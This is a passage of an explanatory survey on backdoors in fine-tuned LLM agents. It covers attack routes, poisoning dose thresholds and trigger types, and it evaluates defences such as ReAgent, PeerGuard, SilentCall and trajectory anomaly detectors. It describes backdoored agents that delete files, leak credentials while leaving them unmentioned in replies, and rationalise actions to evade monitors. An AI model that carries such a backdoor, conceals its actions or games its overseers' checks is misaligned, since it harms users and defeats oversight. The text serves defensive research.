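# Detecting and removing backdoors in fine-tuned LLM agents

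## What a backdoored agent is and what its defender can see

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a machine-learning model act as an attacker chose when a particular trigger is present, and normally otherwise. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, dates the first such attacks to 2017. In the early attacks, the trigger was often a small patch of pixels in an image, and it made the model mislabel the image.

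A large language model (LLM) agent carries out a task over several steps by calling tools or acting in an environment. For example, it might look up orders, click through web pages, edit files or run commands. A backdoor is more dangerous in an agent than in a classifier because it lets the attacker trigger an action rather than a wrong label, and the agent performs that action with whatever permissions its user has granted.

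Developers often make agents by training an existing model further (fine-tuning it) on records of other agents at work. Anyone who can insert altered records into that training data may be able to plant a backdoor. Some proposed defences compare the agent's stated reasoning with its actions, and some look for abnormal behaviour over a whole task. Others try to recover the trigger, inspect the model itself, or train the backdoor out. Which of these a defender can try depends on what the defender has access to, which depends on how the backdoor got in.

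### The agent loop and what fine-tuning teaches

An agent works in a loop. At each step, the model writes a thought, which is its stated reasoning, and an action, and the environment returns an observation. For example, a customer might ask a shop's customer-service agent whether the address on an order is right. The agent's thought might be that it must first identify the customer. Its action is to look up the customer by email address, and the observation is the customer's record, which the agent uses in the next step. The full sequence of thoughts, actions and observations in one task is the trajectory.

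Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write the loop like this:

$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\, ta_{<i},\, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $ta_i$ is the combined thought and action of step $i$, and $o_i$ is the observation that follows. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the probability distribution from which a model with weights $\theta$ draws its next thought and action, given everything so far. $O$ is the environment. The formula follows ReAct, a widely used scheme in which the model reasons in words before each action.

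In a real product, a layer of software called the harness sits between the model and the world. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness gives the model its context (system prompt, tool descriptions and history so far) and an executor runs whatever tool call the model returns. A malicious action in this setting is a well-formed tool call, so the harness runs it exactly as it would run a harmless one.

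To fine-tune an agent, a developer collects trajectories, usually successful ones, and trains the model to reproduce them. Syros and colleagues explain that this training conventionally computes the loss only on the agent's own turns. The system prompt, the request and the observations serve as context, so the model learns to respond to them but isn't directly trained to write them. A backdoor requires no change to this method, because the trigger is in the text the model reads and the malicious action is in the text it learns to produce.

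### One set of weights, two policies

The cleanest definition of an agent backdoor comes from Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*. They write the policy as a function of an observation $o$, and they use the word broadly, for everything the agent has in front of it at a step, the user's instructions included. With $t$ for the trigger and $\theta'$ for the weights after the attack, the backdoored policy is

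$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t \in o, \\ \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi^{\star}$ is the benign policy that does the user's task and $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the malicious one. Both live in the same weights. Somebody who tests the agent without knowing $t$ samples only from $\pi^{\star}$, and a longer test of the same kind gives more samples from $\pi^{\star}$.

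The definition simplifies in two ways. The probability that a real backdoor fires when triggered may be well below one. And a trigger can be any condition the model can recognise, although "$t \in o$" suggests a string that a search could find. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an earlier attack called SilentCall, in which agents behave correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year and from then on add a credential-leaking call alongside their legitimate tool calls. One trigger used by Yang and colleagues is a customer's wish to buy sneakers. Ordinary users can set off such a backdoor without knowing it, so the attacker need not be present.

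### Where the trigger sits and where the harm appears

Two 2024 papers first laid out the forms these attacks can take. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) divide them by how the trigger reaches the agent. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into the agent's input, while in a passive attack, the attacker leaves it in the environment, such as on a web page, for the agent to read. They fine-tuned three models of 6 to 13 billion parameters for operating-system tasks, web navigation and web shopping, using at most 500 backdoor samples. For every combination of model and task, the agent took the malicious action in at least 85% of tests with the trigger and in none without it.

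Yang and colleagues also classify attacks by where the harm appears. Their Query-Attack puts the trigger in the user's request, and their Observation-Attack puts it in something the environment returns. Both change the outcome of the task, for example by making a shopping agent buy one brand of shoe whatever the alternatives. Their Thought-Attack changes only how the agent reaches the outcome, which stays correct. Their example is an agent that always sends translation jobs through one particular tool. The translation is good, but whoever runs the tool can read the user's text.

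With 50 poisoned trajectories, the backdoor fired in 100% of tests when the trigger was in the request and in 78% when it was in an observation. The model apparently detects a trigger less reliably in the middle of a task. But the observation version did less damage to the agent's ordinary work, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the agent's first thought staying normal.

Where the trigger appears and where the harm occurs can vary independently. The harder combination for a defender is a trigger in an observation and harm confined to an intermediate step. Screening user requests and checking final answers will miss both, so the defender needs a record of the whole trajectory.

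*BackdoorAgent* (2026) extends the list of places, sorting attacks by the stage of the workflow they enter (planning, memory or tool use). It reports that, for an agent built on a GPT model, the trigger persisted in about 44% of planning attacks, 60% of tool attacks and 78% of memory attacks. Some of these attacks can work without changing the model. A poisoned memory store, for example, lies outside the weights, so retraining the model does not remove it. The rest of this account covers learned backdoors, which fine-tuning leaves in the weights.

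### The running example: agents that leak customer data

Boisvert and colleagues built the most useful single test bed for the defences, a set of backdoored agents that steal data. When an agent meets the trigger, it sends private information about the user or the user's goal to an outside server, then carries on with the task. The test bed uses two benchmarks: τ-bench, where an agent handles simulated customers of a shop or an airline by calling tools, and WebArena, where it navigates websites.

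They consider three routes by which a developer could end up with such an agent.

The most direct way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training trajectories. The attacker poses as a training data supplier and provides some trajectories that pair an innocent-looking observation containing the trigger with the malicious action.

The attacker can also supply a base model that already has the backdoor, which a developer downloads and fine-tunes on clean data. In these experiments, the backdoor nearly always survived the fine-tuning.

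The last route requires no access to the data or the model. Developers increasingly gather trajectories by running a strong teacher agent in an environment, then fine-tune a cheaper student model on them. An attacker who controls a web page or tool in that environment can plant instructions there. The teacher follows them, the trajectories record its misbehaviour, and the student learns it. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning.

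For the first route, they looked for the smallest number of poisoned samples that works. On τ-bench, they mixed poisoned trajectories into about 4,000 clean ones. With 40 poisoned trajectories, the agent never leaked data. With 80, it leaked data in about 1% of triggered tasks, and with 100 (2.5% of the set), in 97%. On WebArena, where each sample is a single step and the clean set holds 45,000 samples, the backdoor first appeared at 225 poisoned samples (0.5%) and reached 99% at 454. The exact thresholds are specific to these triggers and models, but the sharp rise carries over to others. A check that removes half of the poisoned material may therefore end the attack or change nothing, depending on whether the remainder is below or above the threshold.

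The poisoned models tested by Boisvert and colleagues came near to clean ones in task success, though the paper says they matched. Their 7-billion-parameter model completed 41.7% of the τ-bench shop tasks after clean fine-tuning, and between 35.4% and 39.1% after poisoned fine-tuning. Each figure has a standard error of roughly 2.6 points, so even the largest gap is only suggestive. A developer in the field would have no cleanly fine-tuned version to compare with, and would be pleased to see task success rise from 22.6% before fine-tuning to over 35% after it.

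Larger models were no more resistant to the backdoor. At a 5% dose, it fired in 47% of triggered tasks in a model of 3 billion parameters, and in more than 99% in models of 7, 14 and 32 billion. The type of action did matter. When the researchers trained a web agent to abandon its task and go to the attacker's site, the attack worked 69% of the time and task success fell to 5%. Any developer would notice that drop, whereas a leak goes unnoticed because it doesn't interfere with the task.

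In the environment-poisoning attack, the planted instruction is itself the trigger, so part of the effect is plain prompt injection, in which a model obeys text that it should have treated as data. Boisvert and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, the same text misled the student model in 17% of cases on τ-bench and 41% on WebArena. After fine-tuning on the teacher's poisoned trajectories, the rates rose to 100% and about 92%, so nearly half of the final effect on WebArena was present before training.

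These models are small by present standards, but newer agents can also be backdoored. Syros and colleagues reached attack success rates of up to 96.2% on heavily trained open-weight models in current coding harnesses. Poisoned fine-tuning alone degraded the models' general coding performance, which the researchers had to repair separately, so hiding the backdoor takes more work here than it did on τ-bench. Backdoors can also enter during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted in 0.1% of a model's pretraining text survived the harmless training that turned the model into an agent.

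### Counting successes and alarms

Two of the four rates that recur in this literature are the attack success rate and the task success rate. In an invented example, an agent handles 1,000 tasks, and the trigger appears in 100 of them. The agent carries out the malicious action in 90 of those 100, so the attack success rate is 90%. It completes 400 of the 1,000 tasks correctly, so the task success rate is 40%.

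In the same example, a detector reads every trajectory. It flags 72 of the 90 malicious ones, a true positive rate of 80%, and 91 of the 910 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 10%. It misses the other 18 malicious trajectories, so the attack success rate drops from 90% to 18% when counting only undetected attacks.

This detector is much less useful when triggers are rare, as they presumably are in ordinary use. If the same 100 triggered tasks were among 100,000 tasks, it would raise 72 true alarms and 9,991 false ones, so only about one alarm in 140 would be real. A true positive rate quoted without its false positive rate is therefore almost no help in judging whether a detector is usable.

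The attack success rate has traps of its own:

- An honest agent can score above zero. Yang and colleagues count a success whenever the agent goes for the attacker's brand, and in their observation test clean models did so 7% to 9% of the time. Leaking data to one specific server does not happen by accident, so the figures of Boisvert and colleagues have no such floor.
- Papers count attempts differently. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports 92.7% for its better trigger, but as a "Pass@32" rate, which credits the attack if any one of 32 attempts succeeds. That is a far easier bar than one attempt per task.
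- The rate measures execution only. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent can go on recognising a trigger after it has stopped carrying out the malicious action. An attack success rate of zero is compatible with that.

Syros and colleagues also track a false-trigger rate, the probability of the malicious action when no trigger is present, which was zero in the invented example. Wang and colleagues use a "follow step ratio", the share of the agent's other steps that are correct. Measures of ordinary performance matter because a defence that breaks the model also brings attack success to zero, but they seem easy to leave out. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences give an attack success rate, while only 48% and 39% report accuracy on clean inputs.

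### What the defender has in hand

Defenders in these papers typically know neither the trigger nor the malicious action. The information and access they do have vary widely, and listing them is clearer than using the usual labels, which papers define differently. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reserves "gray-box" for a defender who can read the probabilities of output tokens, whereas Abad and colleagues use it for everything between full access and none.

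| The defender holds | What that allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Probing with test prompts; screening requests and replies | Any look inside the model; any repair |
| Logs of whole trajectories, with some known to be benign | Comparing thoughts with actions; flagging abnormal trajectories | Repair |
| Token probabilities | Flagging unusual confidence in the output | Repair |
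| Weights of the suspect model | Reading internal activations; searching for the trigger | Knowing what fine-tuning changed |
| Those weights and a clean base model | Measuring what fine-tuning changed | Knowing which change is the harmful one |
| Those weights, clean data and computing power | Further training to remove the backdoor | Proof that it has gone |
| The training trajectories | Screening them before training | A backdoor already in the base model |

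The defender with the least access appears in *Probe before You Talk* (2025), where the attacker keeps the model on a server and the victim can only send it text. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes much the same limits for someone who has downloaded a model. That person has the weights on disk, but the paper assumes they cannot inspect the weights or compare them with the original, which is plausible enough for a casual user.

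A company that runs the model as a service is better off. *SpecGuard* (2026) relies on speculative decoding, a speed-up in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The operator logs the acceptances, learns the normal acceptance rate from a little benign traffic, and looks for deviations from that rate. The method adds almost no overhead, but it requires a draft model without a backdoor. *ConfGuard* (2025) needs even less information, using only the probability of the most likely token at each position.

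A defender's ability to detect a backdoor from the weights depends largely on whether a clean reference exists. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a strong defender, who has a known-clean copy of the base model, from one who has only the suspect checkpoint. The strong defender can subtract one set of weights from the other and look for rows that changed unusually. A defender with only the checkpoint cannot run that test and would need a different statistic, validated separately.

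The three attack routes described by Boisvert and colleagues put defenders in different rows of the table. A developer who bought poisoned trajectories, or whose teacher agent produced them, still has the trajectories, the fine-tuned weights and a clean base model whose weights can be subtracted from them. A developer who downloaded a backdoored base model has clean training data, which doesn't help find the source of the backdoor, and a compromised reference model. Subtracting that model's weights cancels the change the defender wants to find. This developer can still watch the agent's behaviour or try to train the backdoor out. *Plato's Form* (2026) considers a defender in roughly this position, a service that receives a suspect model and may analyse it and fine-tune it on public or synthetic data, but doesn't know the trigger, the target output or the kind of task in which the backdoor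 operates.

Even a defender with good access does not know where to look, because an agent's task runs over many steps and any of them could be the malicious one. Yang and colleagues tried a detector from text classification that reads the model's internal activations, set to raise false alarms on 5% of clean cases. It missed 95% of the attacks triggered by a request. When they gave it the step to examine, which no real defender would know, it still missed 83%. When the trigger was in an observation, it missed every attack, with or without that information. They suggest that the detector fails because the harmful part is a short phrase inside a long thought, and the rest of the thought masks it.

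### The attacker who knows the defence

The access levels above describe the defender, but the attacker may also know about the defences. Li and colleagues list this awareness among the dimensions on which attackers differ. An adaptive attack is designed by somebody who knows the defence and tries to defeat it. For example, if a detector looks for thoughts that do not match actions, the adaptive attacker aims for a backdoor that keeps the agent's thoughts and actions consistent.

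The data-leaking agents are not adaptive in this sense. Boisvert and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the agent's public interface (the format of its observations and the actions it may take), and their threat models do not require knowledge of any defence. A defence that fails against these agents has therefore failed against a fairly easy opponent, while one that succeeds has yet to be tested against a harder one.

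Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 defence papers and found that about 58% consider an adaptive attacker. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Most of those papers concern image models, where the attacker has only an input and a label to work with. An attacker of agents can also shape the reasoning, the choice of step and the form of the tool call.

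## Checking the agent's stated reasoning against its actions

An attacker who hijacks an agent has to fit a malicious action into a task that doesn't call for it. The agent's thought at that step either stays on the user's task and doesn't match the action, or calls for the action and doesn't match the user's request. Anyone who runs an agent can log its trajectory, and someone who reads that log should find the contradiction without knowing the trigger or the malicious action in advance and without access to the weights.

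This kind of check predates its use on agents. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (2024) treats a backdoor as a shortcut from trigger to output that skips the reasoning. Its method makes a language model reason step by step, then checks whether the steps support the answer. According to the summary in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, the method caught over 80% of triggered inputs in most cases, but may do worse with small models that reason poorly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, gives the same explanation for why a mismatch between reasoning and answer is a warning sign.

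Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to agents in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, using a system called ReAgent. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) still described dedicated backdoor defences for agents as scarce, so ReAgent remains the main test of the argument on fine-tuned agents.

### Two comparisons and a dilemma

ReAgent first checks each step as the agent works. With $T_i$ for the thought and $A_i$ for the action at step $i$, it computes a score

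$$e_i = \mathbf{1}[A_i \text{ fits } T_i],$$

which is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

When the task is over, ReAgent gives the thoughts to the agent's underlying model $M$ and asks it, with a prompt $p$, to guess what the user wanted. It then compares the guess $q'$ with the real request $q$:

$$q' = M(T_1, \dots, T_n \mid p), \qquad r = \mathbf{1}[q' \text{ fits } q].$$

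A zero from either check flags the task. The agent's own model makes all of these judgements, using a few worked examples from the same kind of task, and must explain its verdict and name the suspicious action. In the final comparison, it looks mainly for intentions in the guessed request that the real one lacks. Guessing the request presumably helps because the model does so without seeing the real one, so it has less opportunity to explain away a stray deletion.

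A backdoor designed to avoid one of these two checks is exposed to the other. An action-only backdoor changes what the agent does but leaves its thought unchanged, so the step-by-step check can catch the mismatch. A thought-action backdoor gets past that check by also writing the malicious step into the thought, but the step should then appear in the reconstructed request.

This argument has two gaps that are apparent without any experiment. First, the reconstruction happens only after the task has finished, so if a thought-action backdoor deletes a file, the check meant to catch it can report the loss but can't prevent it. Second, "consistent" is a loose judgement. A thought can be a plausible reading of the request, and an action a plausible way to carry out the thought, even though the user would never have accepted the action. ReAgent compares thoughts with actions and thoughts with the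 request, but never actions with the request directly.

### A file deletion followed through both checks

In the operating-system test, the trigger is the string ".txt" in the user's request, and the malicious action deletes text files. In one published example, a user asks how often the word "error" occurs in a file called system.txt.

The agent's first thought is that it needs to look at the file's contents. Its action prints the file, then deletes every text file in the parent directory. The step-by-step check flags this action because the thought doesn't mention the deletion, and its explanation quotes the offending command. In the next two steps, the agent counts the matching lines and answers "3", and both steps pass the check.

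The model then reconstructs the request from the thoughts as counting the occurrences of "error" in the log file. This matches the real request, so the second check finds nothing. The user would have received a plausible answer, and without the first check, the deletion would have gone undetected. If the agent had written in its thought that it must delete the text files, only the second check should have caught the deletion. The action would have matched the thought, but the reconstructed request would have included a deletion that nobody requested.

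A second published example, from the database test, is less clear. The user asks the agent to set the salary of full-time sales staff to 50,000. The agent does so and then deletes those employees from the table, while its thoughts mention only the update. The first check catches the deletion. But the reconstructed request also includes the deletion, even though the printed thoughts don't mention it. The reconstruction prompt for database tasks refers to "thoughts and SQL command traces", so the model had probably seen the commands too. The verdict also contradicts itself by calling the two requests consistent and then listing the deletion as suspicious.

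When Li and colleagues ran each check alone, the step-by-step check generally did better on action-only backdoors and the reconstruction did better on thought-action ones, as the dilemma predicts. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, however, the reconstruction did about as well as the step-by-step check even on action-only backdoors. Li and colleagues suggest that a strong model can reconstruct the malicious intention from a single step. The example above may explain this result. If the model could read the actions, the result is unsurprising, but the two checks are then less separate than the formulas imply.

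### How often the malicious action escaped

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is closed, and two open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, on agent trajectories for operating-system tasks, database tasks and web shopping. Half the training trajectories were poisoned. They added 2,000 ordinary conversations to prevent overfitting and kept a fifth of the task data for testing.

The database trigger is the word "update", which makes the agent delete rows from the table it is updating. The shopping trigger is "sneaker", which makes the agent buy Adidas. All three triggers are in the user's request, so the experiments do not cover triggers that appear in the agent's observations.

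In these results, "attack success" means that the malicious action escaped detection. An attack that ReAgent caught counts as a failure even if the files were deleted. Each cell in the table below gives the attack success rate, followed by the false positive rate.

| Task and backdoor | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system, thought-action | 24% / 5% | 30% / 4% | 28% / 4% |
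| Operating system, action-only | 44% / 5% | 47% / 6% | 24% / 3% |
| Database, thought-action | 4% / 8% | 6% / 7% | 10% / 6% |
| Database, action-only | 2% / 10% | 14% / 5% | 33% / 8% |
| Web shopping, thought-action | 12% / 17% | 16% / 24% | 37% / 16% |
| Web shopping, action-only | 10% / 12% | 21% / 17% | 48% / 22% |

Detection worked best on database tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo, where only 2% to 4% of attacks went undetected. It worked worst on the action-only shopping attack on Llama3-8B, where 48% went undetected. The average over all 18 cells is about 23%.

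Action-only attacks escaped detection more often than thought-action attacks, at an average of 27% versus 19%. This is odd, because an agent that thinks about reading a file and then deletes other files has plainly contradicted itself. Yet with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mistral-7B, nearly half of those deletions went undetected. The dilemma can be sound but of limited use, because it guarantees only that the trajectory contains a contradiction, not that a detector will find it.

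The worked examples in the prompts may have helped on the database tasks, because two of them closely resemble the attack under test, which appends an unrequested statement. One shows the judge an extra SQL statement that the thought doesn't mention, and the other shows a reconstructed request with an unrequested update to a table. A defender in practice wouldn't know what form the attack takes and might choose less relevant examples.

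The 50% poisoning rate is meant to represent a strong attacker. Such a high rate should make the backdoor activate reliably, but it may not make the malicious action harder to spot, since the checks use only what the agent writes and does.

False positive rates ranged from 3% to 24%, averaging under 5% on operating-system tasks and 18% on shopping. Li and colleagues attribute the false positives to slightly inaccurate reconstructions, such as "within my price range" where the user had written "below $40.00", and to a judge that treats harmless rewording as a change of meaning. In one case, the judge rated "need to purchase" as more urgent than "looking for". For agents with no backdoor, they report false positive rates only on operating-system tasks (5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 6% for Llama3-8B), not on shopping, where false positives were most common.

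### Other defences on the same agents

ReAgent did much better than the alternatives, though most of them were designed for something else.

Rephrasing the user's request before the agent sees it left escape rates of 46% to 99%. It fails because the trigger is part of what the user wants, so a rephrased request for sneakers still mentions sneakers in some form. Pruning, which removes the 20% of the model's parameters closest to zero, left escape rates of 69% to 99% on the two open-weight models. Both methods have a false positive rate of zero, but only because neither raises alarms.

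SelfCheckGPT, a method for detecting made-up facts, samples several responses and checks whether they agree. It missed 52% to 94% of attacks and had a false positive rate of 7% to 32%. It presumably missed so many because a backdoor that fires reliably gives much the same malicious response each time, so the samples agree.

ONION looks for words that make a sentence less fluent, on the theory that a trigger is an odd insertion. Li and colleagues ranked the words of triggered requests by ONION's suspicion score, but did not measure an escape rate. The nonsense trigger "cf", common in older work, always ranked first. Their own triggers ranked about 21st on average, because ".txt" and "update" are ordinary words in a request to an agent. They also tried clean fine-tuning on one agent, with little effect.

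The comparison includes no figure for an undefended agent. This doesn't matter for database tasks, where 97% to 99% of attacks got past the rephrasing defence, which shows that the backdoor fired nearly every time. On operating-system tasks with the thought-action backdoor, only 46% to 58% of attacks got past it. Because rephrasing seemed useless on the database tasks, some of the other attacks may have failed because the backdoor never fired.

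Asking ReAgent's judge to explain its verdict reduced the escape rate from 14% to 10% and the false positive rate from 38% to 6%. The explanation is therefore the main reason false alarms are rare enough to tolerate, and the researchers also recommend it as a help to users. Replacing the judge with a numerical measure of text similarity worked poorly, because such measures score a request and its reconstruction as nearly identical when they differ by one word, such as "Adidas", whether or not that word matters.

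With GPT-4o, the most capable model in the experiments, ReAgent missed 12% of operating-system attacks and had a 6% false positive rate. The lowest miss rate among the smaller models on the same task was twice as high. SelfCheckGPT, a generic self-consistency check, improved even more with GPT-4o, missing 23% of attacks with a 7% false positive rate. ReAgent's lead over SelfCheckGPT may therefore depend partly on the model being weak, although a single task is thin evidence either way.

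### A compromised model as its own judge

ReAgent asks a model that an attacker has tampered with whether it has misbehaved, so it relies on the model's remaining abilities. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that the model keeps its basic analytical abilities and can explain its reasoning, because nobody would deploy an agent that couldn't. This is reasonable, since an attacker who wants the agent to be used has to leave most of its competence intact.

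Their results partly support the assumption, since poisoned models caught most of their own malicious actions even though the judge's prompt can contain the trigger. Related work on text classifiers is also encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* recounts that Ge and colleagues (2025) asked backdoored models to explain their outputs. The explanations were usually coherent for clean inputs but often illogical for triggered ones, and in about 17% of triggered cases the model named the trigger word as its reason.

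But an agent that can judge well may still not judge honestly. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning data could also include examples of the checking procedure. ReAgent doesn't test agents poisoned with such examples, so its figures apply only to attackers who didn't expect the check.

The check also depends on how faithful the stated reasoning is, meaning how far it reflects what drives the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a test of 12 open-weight models in which faithfulness scores ranged from about 40% to 90%. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) states that current agents have no objective that makes their reasoning faithful before they act on it.

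ReAgent does not need the agent's thoughts to be fully faithful. If a thought mentions only a log file but the action deletes other files, the thought is unfaithful by omission, and the step-by-step check is designed to catch this kind of mismatch. The check can miss rationalisation, where the thought gives an acceptable reason for an action that the backdoor caused, because the thought, the action and the user's request can then all agree.

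### Giving the check to another model

Later proposals, and one that slightly preceded ReAgent, do not rely on the suspected agent to judge itself. In *PeerGuard* (Fan and Li, 2025), two agents answer the same question with written-out reasoning, then check each other's reasoning for contradictions. Fan and Li tested GPT-4o and Llama3-70B on multiple-choice questions, with a backdoor that made an agent answer C whenever the trigger appeared. In one published example, both agents reason correctly that gravity keeps the planets in orbit, which is option A, but answer C, and each spots the other's contradiction.

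PeerGuard detected 77% to 97% of triggered answers, with false positive rates of about 0.5% to 8%, even when both agents were compromised. The detection rate depended heavily on how the agents wrote out their reasoning. It fell to between 39% and 77% when Fan and Li replaced their detailed template with a bare instruction to think step by step, and to between 12% and 49% when they used automatically generated examples of reasoning.

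However, these figures are weak evidence about fine-tuned backdoors, because Fan and Li planted theirs through instructions in the prompt. The weights of both models were clean, and the "compromised" judge was an ordinary model that had read a bad instruction. Contradictions are also unusually clear in multiple choice, where an agent might reason its way to A and then answer C, whereas it may be debatable whether a tool call follows from the thought before it.

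Having agents check one another gives the attacker another route. *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger* (2026) describes backdoors that activate once messages from several peers together provide enough evidence. Earlier messages may look benign, so a peer inspecting them would have no contradiction to report.

*TraceGuard* (2026) uses a separate verifier to mark each step of a model's reasoning as supported or unsupported. This is meant to find where the logic breaks, even when the final answer looks harmless or the model has justified it after the fact. It targets rationalisation more directly than ReAgent does, but a rationalisation in which every step is valid would still pass.

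*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most practical results. Its method checks whether the user's request warrants each tool call, without considering what the agent says. The agents tested carry the date-triggered backdoor described earlier, which uploads the user's credentials. In the poisoned training examples, the agent makes the upload but never mentions it in later replies, and this was enough to teach the agents not to mention it either. At the model's most deterministic setting, none of the replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers gave the unpoisoned base model the same call and its result, over 90% of its replies mentioned the upload.

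Fine-tuning can make an agent's account of its work worthless as evidence, even when nobody is trying to train it to conceal anything. But the upload still has to appear as a tool call. A small 66-million-parameter classifier screens every call for danger, and a separate language model then reads the conversation and judges the calls that the classifier marks as critical. The classifier alone caught every upload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. Adding a judge with 2 billion parameters kept detection at 100% and reduced false positives to 1.73%, but added about half a second per call. A judge with 0.8 billion parameters cleared two uploads that the classifier had caught.

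The 100% detection rate is easy to overrate. Pallakonda and colleagues stress that every malicious call in the test was the same upload in a different conversation, and sending credentials to an outside server is among the most blatant malicious actions. The 1.73% false-alarm rate is per call, so if errors were independent, an agent that makes 50 calls in a task would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm.

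Comparing each action with the request closes the gap left by ReAgent's two indirect comparisons. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) shows why the check must examine single actions. A cooking assistant that suggests recipes and also switches on the microphone may pass a check of its whole trajectory, because the trajectory serves the user's request even though the recording serves only the attacker. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) proposes a stricter version for misaligned actions in general. An external guardrail checks whether evidence in the agent's context supports each proposed call. If not, it blocks the call and asks the user.

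### Malicious actions that fit the request

All of these checks depend on the malicious action conflicting with the user's request or the agent's stated reasoning. Li and colleagues concede that ReAgent struggles when there is no such conflict. Their example is a backdoor that makes the agent buy Adidas when a user asks for sneakers. A clean agent would have considered every brand, but the purchase still satisfies the request, and a thought such as "this pair looks suitable" matches the action.

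This concession seems hard to reconcile with the results, since the tests used this same shopping attack and only 10% to 12% of the attacks escaped detection with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The published example suggests how ReAgent caught the rest. The agent's thought names Adidas before it searches, so the reconstructed request includes the brand, and the judge flags the extra word. But the user had asked for Stan Smith sneakers, which are an Adidas model, so any correct purchase would have been Adidas. An agent without a backdoor could have been flagged too if it named the brand in its thoughts.

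The false positive rates don't show how often that would happen, because they come from requests without the trigger word. They don't cover an honest agent that shops for sneakers and happens to prefer Adidas. Some honest agents will prefer Adidas, as the clean models of Yang and colleagues occasionally did.

The same difficulty affects the Thought-Attack described earlier, since using a translation tool is a sensible way to do a translation job. Data theft can also be made to look like part of the task. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, describe a backdoored agent that reads stored user information and sends it out inside what looks like an ordinary retrieval call. According to Pallakonda and colleagues, two existing guardrail tools, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop this attack. A judge that checks only whether the task calls for retrieval would let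 the call through. It would also have to examine the call's contents and check whether the search needs the user's private details.

Even that question doesn't help detect the sneaker backdoor, because the call's contents and purpose are both innocent. The bias toward Adidas shows only across many purchases, and ReAgent's two checks each cover only one task.

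## Looking for abnormal trajectories

An operator who keeps logs can also ignore what the agent says about its actions and check whether the run as a whole looks normal. This kind of detector uses the tools the agent called, the order of the calls and the amount of data that passed through them, so it needs neither honest reasoning from the agent nor access to its weights. It also does not have to judge whether one action fits one request, which is the judgement that goes wrong with the sneaker backdoor.

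### Harm that no single step contains

The main argument for reading the whole run is that an attacker can spread the harm over steps that each look harmless. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, turn this into a theorem. They consider a monitor that scores one step at a time and sees some view of it, $v(x_i)$, such as the text of a message. This view follows one distribution in benign runs, $P^v_{\mathrm{ben},i}$, and another in attacked runs, $P^v_{\mathrm{att},i}$. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If that distance is at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, then any monitor with this view obeys

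$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}\big(P^v_{\mathrm{ben},i},\, P^v_{\mathrm{att},i}\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates per step. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a monitor that flags 5% of benign steps can catch at most 10% of the attack's steps. A bigger model or more training data won't change that, because the evidence isn't in the view.

Hu and Wang tested the idea on attacks that several agents carry out in pieces. They measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, a trained detector scored 0.82 to 0.84 against crudely split attacks. When each fragment looked benign, its score fell to about 0.50. Joining the fragments into one long text didn't help, but a detector that checked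 whether they fit together into a single object reached 1.000. A wider view therefore helps only if the detector examines the right property of the whole, and a defender who doesn't know the attack has to guess which property that is.

The argument is weaker for learned backdoors in a single agent. The data-leaking agents of Boisvert and colleagues do all their harm in one tool call, so the rest of the run is useful mainly as context, since a call to an outside server may be routine in one task and out of place in another. However, *BackdoorAgent* describes malicious effects that appear late and are mixed with benign reasoning, memory retrieval and tool outputs, which may be why token-probability signals were faint in its tests.

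### Outliers and labelled examples

Most detectors start by turning a trajectory into a list of numbers, called features. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, uses 51 of them:

- 10 describe timing, such as the average delay between steps.
- 15 describe the sequence of actions, such as how many different pairs of consecutive actions occur and whether the run loops.
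- 12 describe tool use, such as the number of files the agent read.
- 14 describe the flow of data, such as the size of the largest output.

If a shop agent interrupts an order query to send a customer's record elsewhere, its trajectory might contain an unusual pair of actions and an unusually large output.

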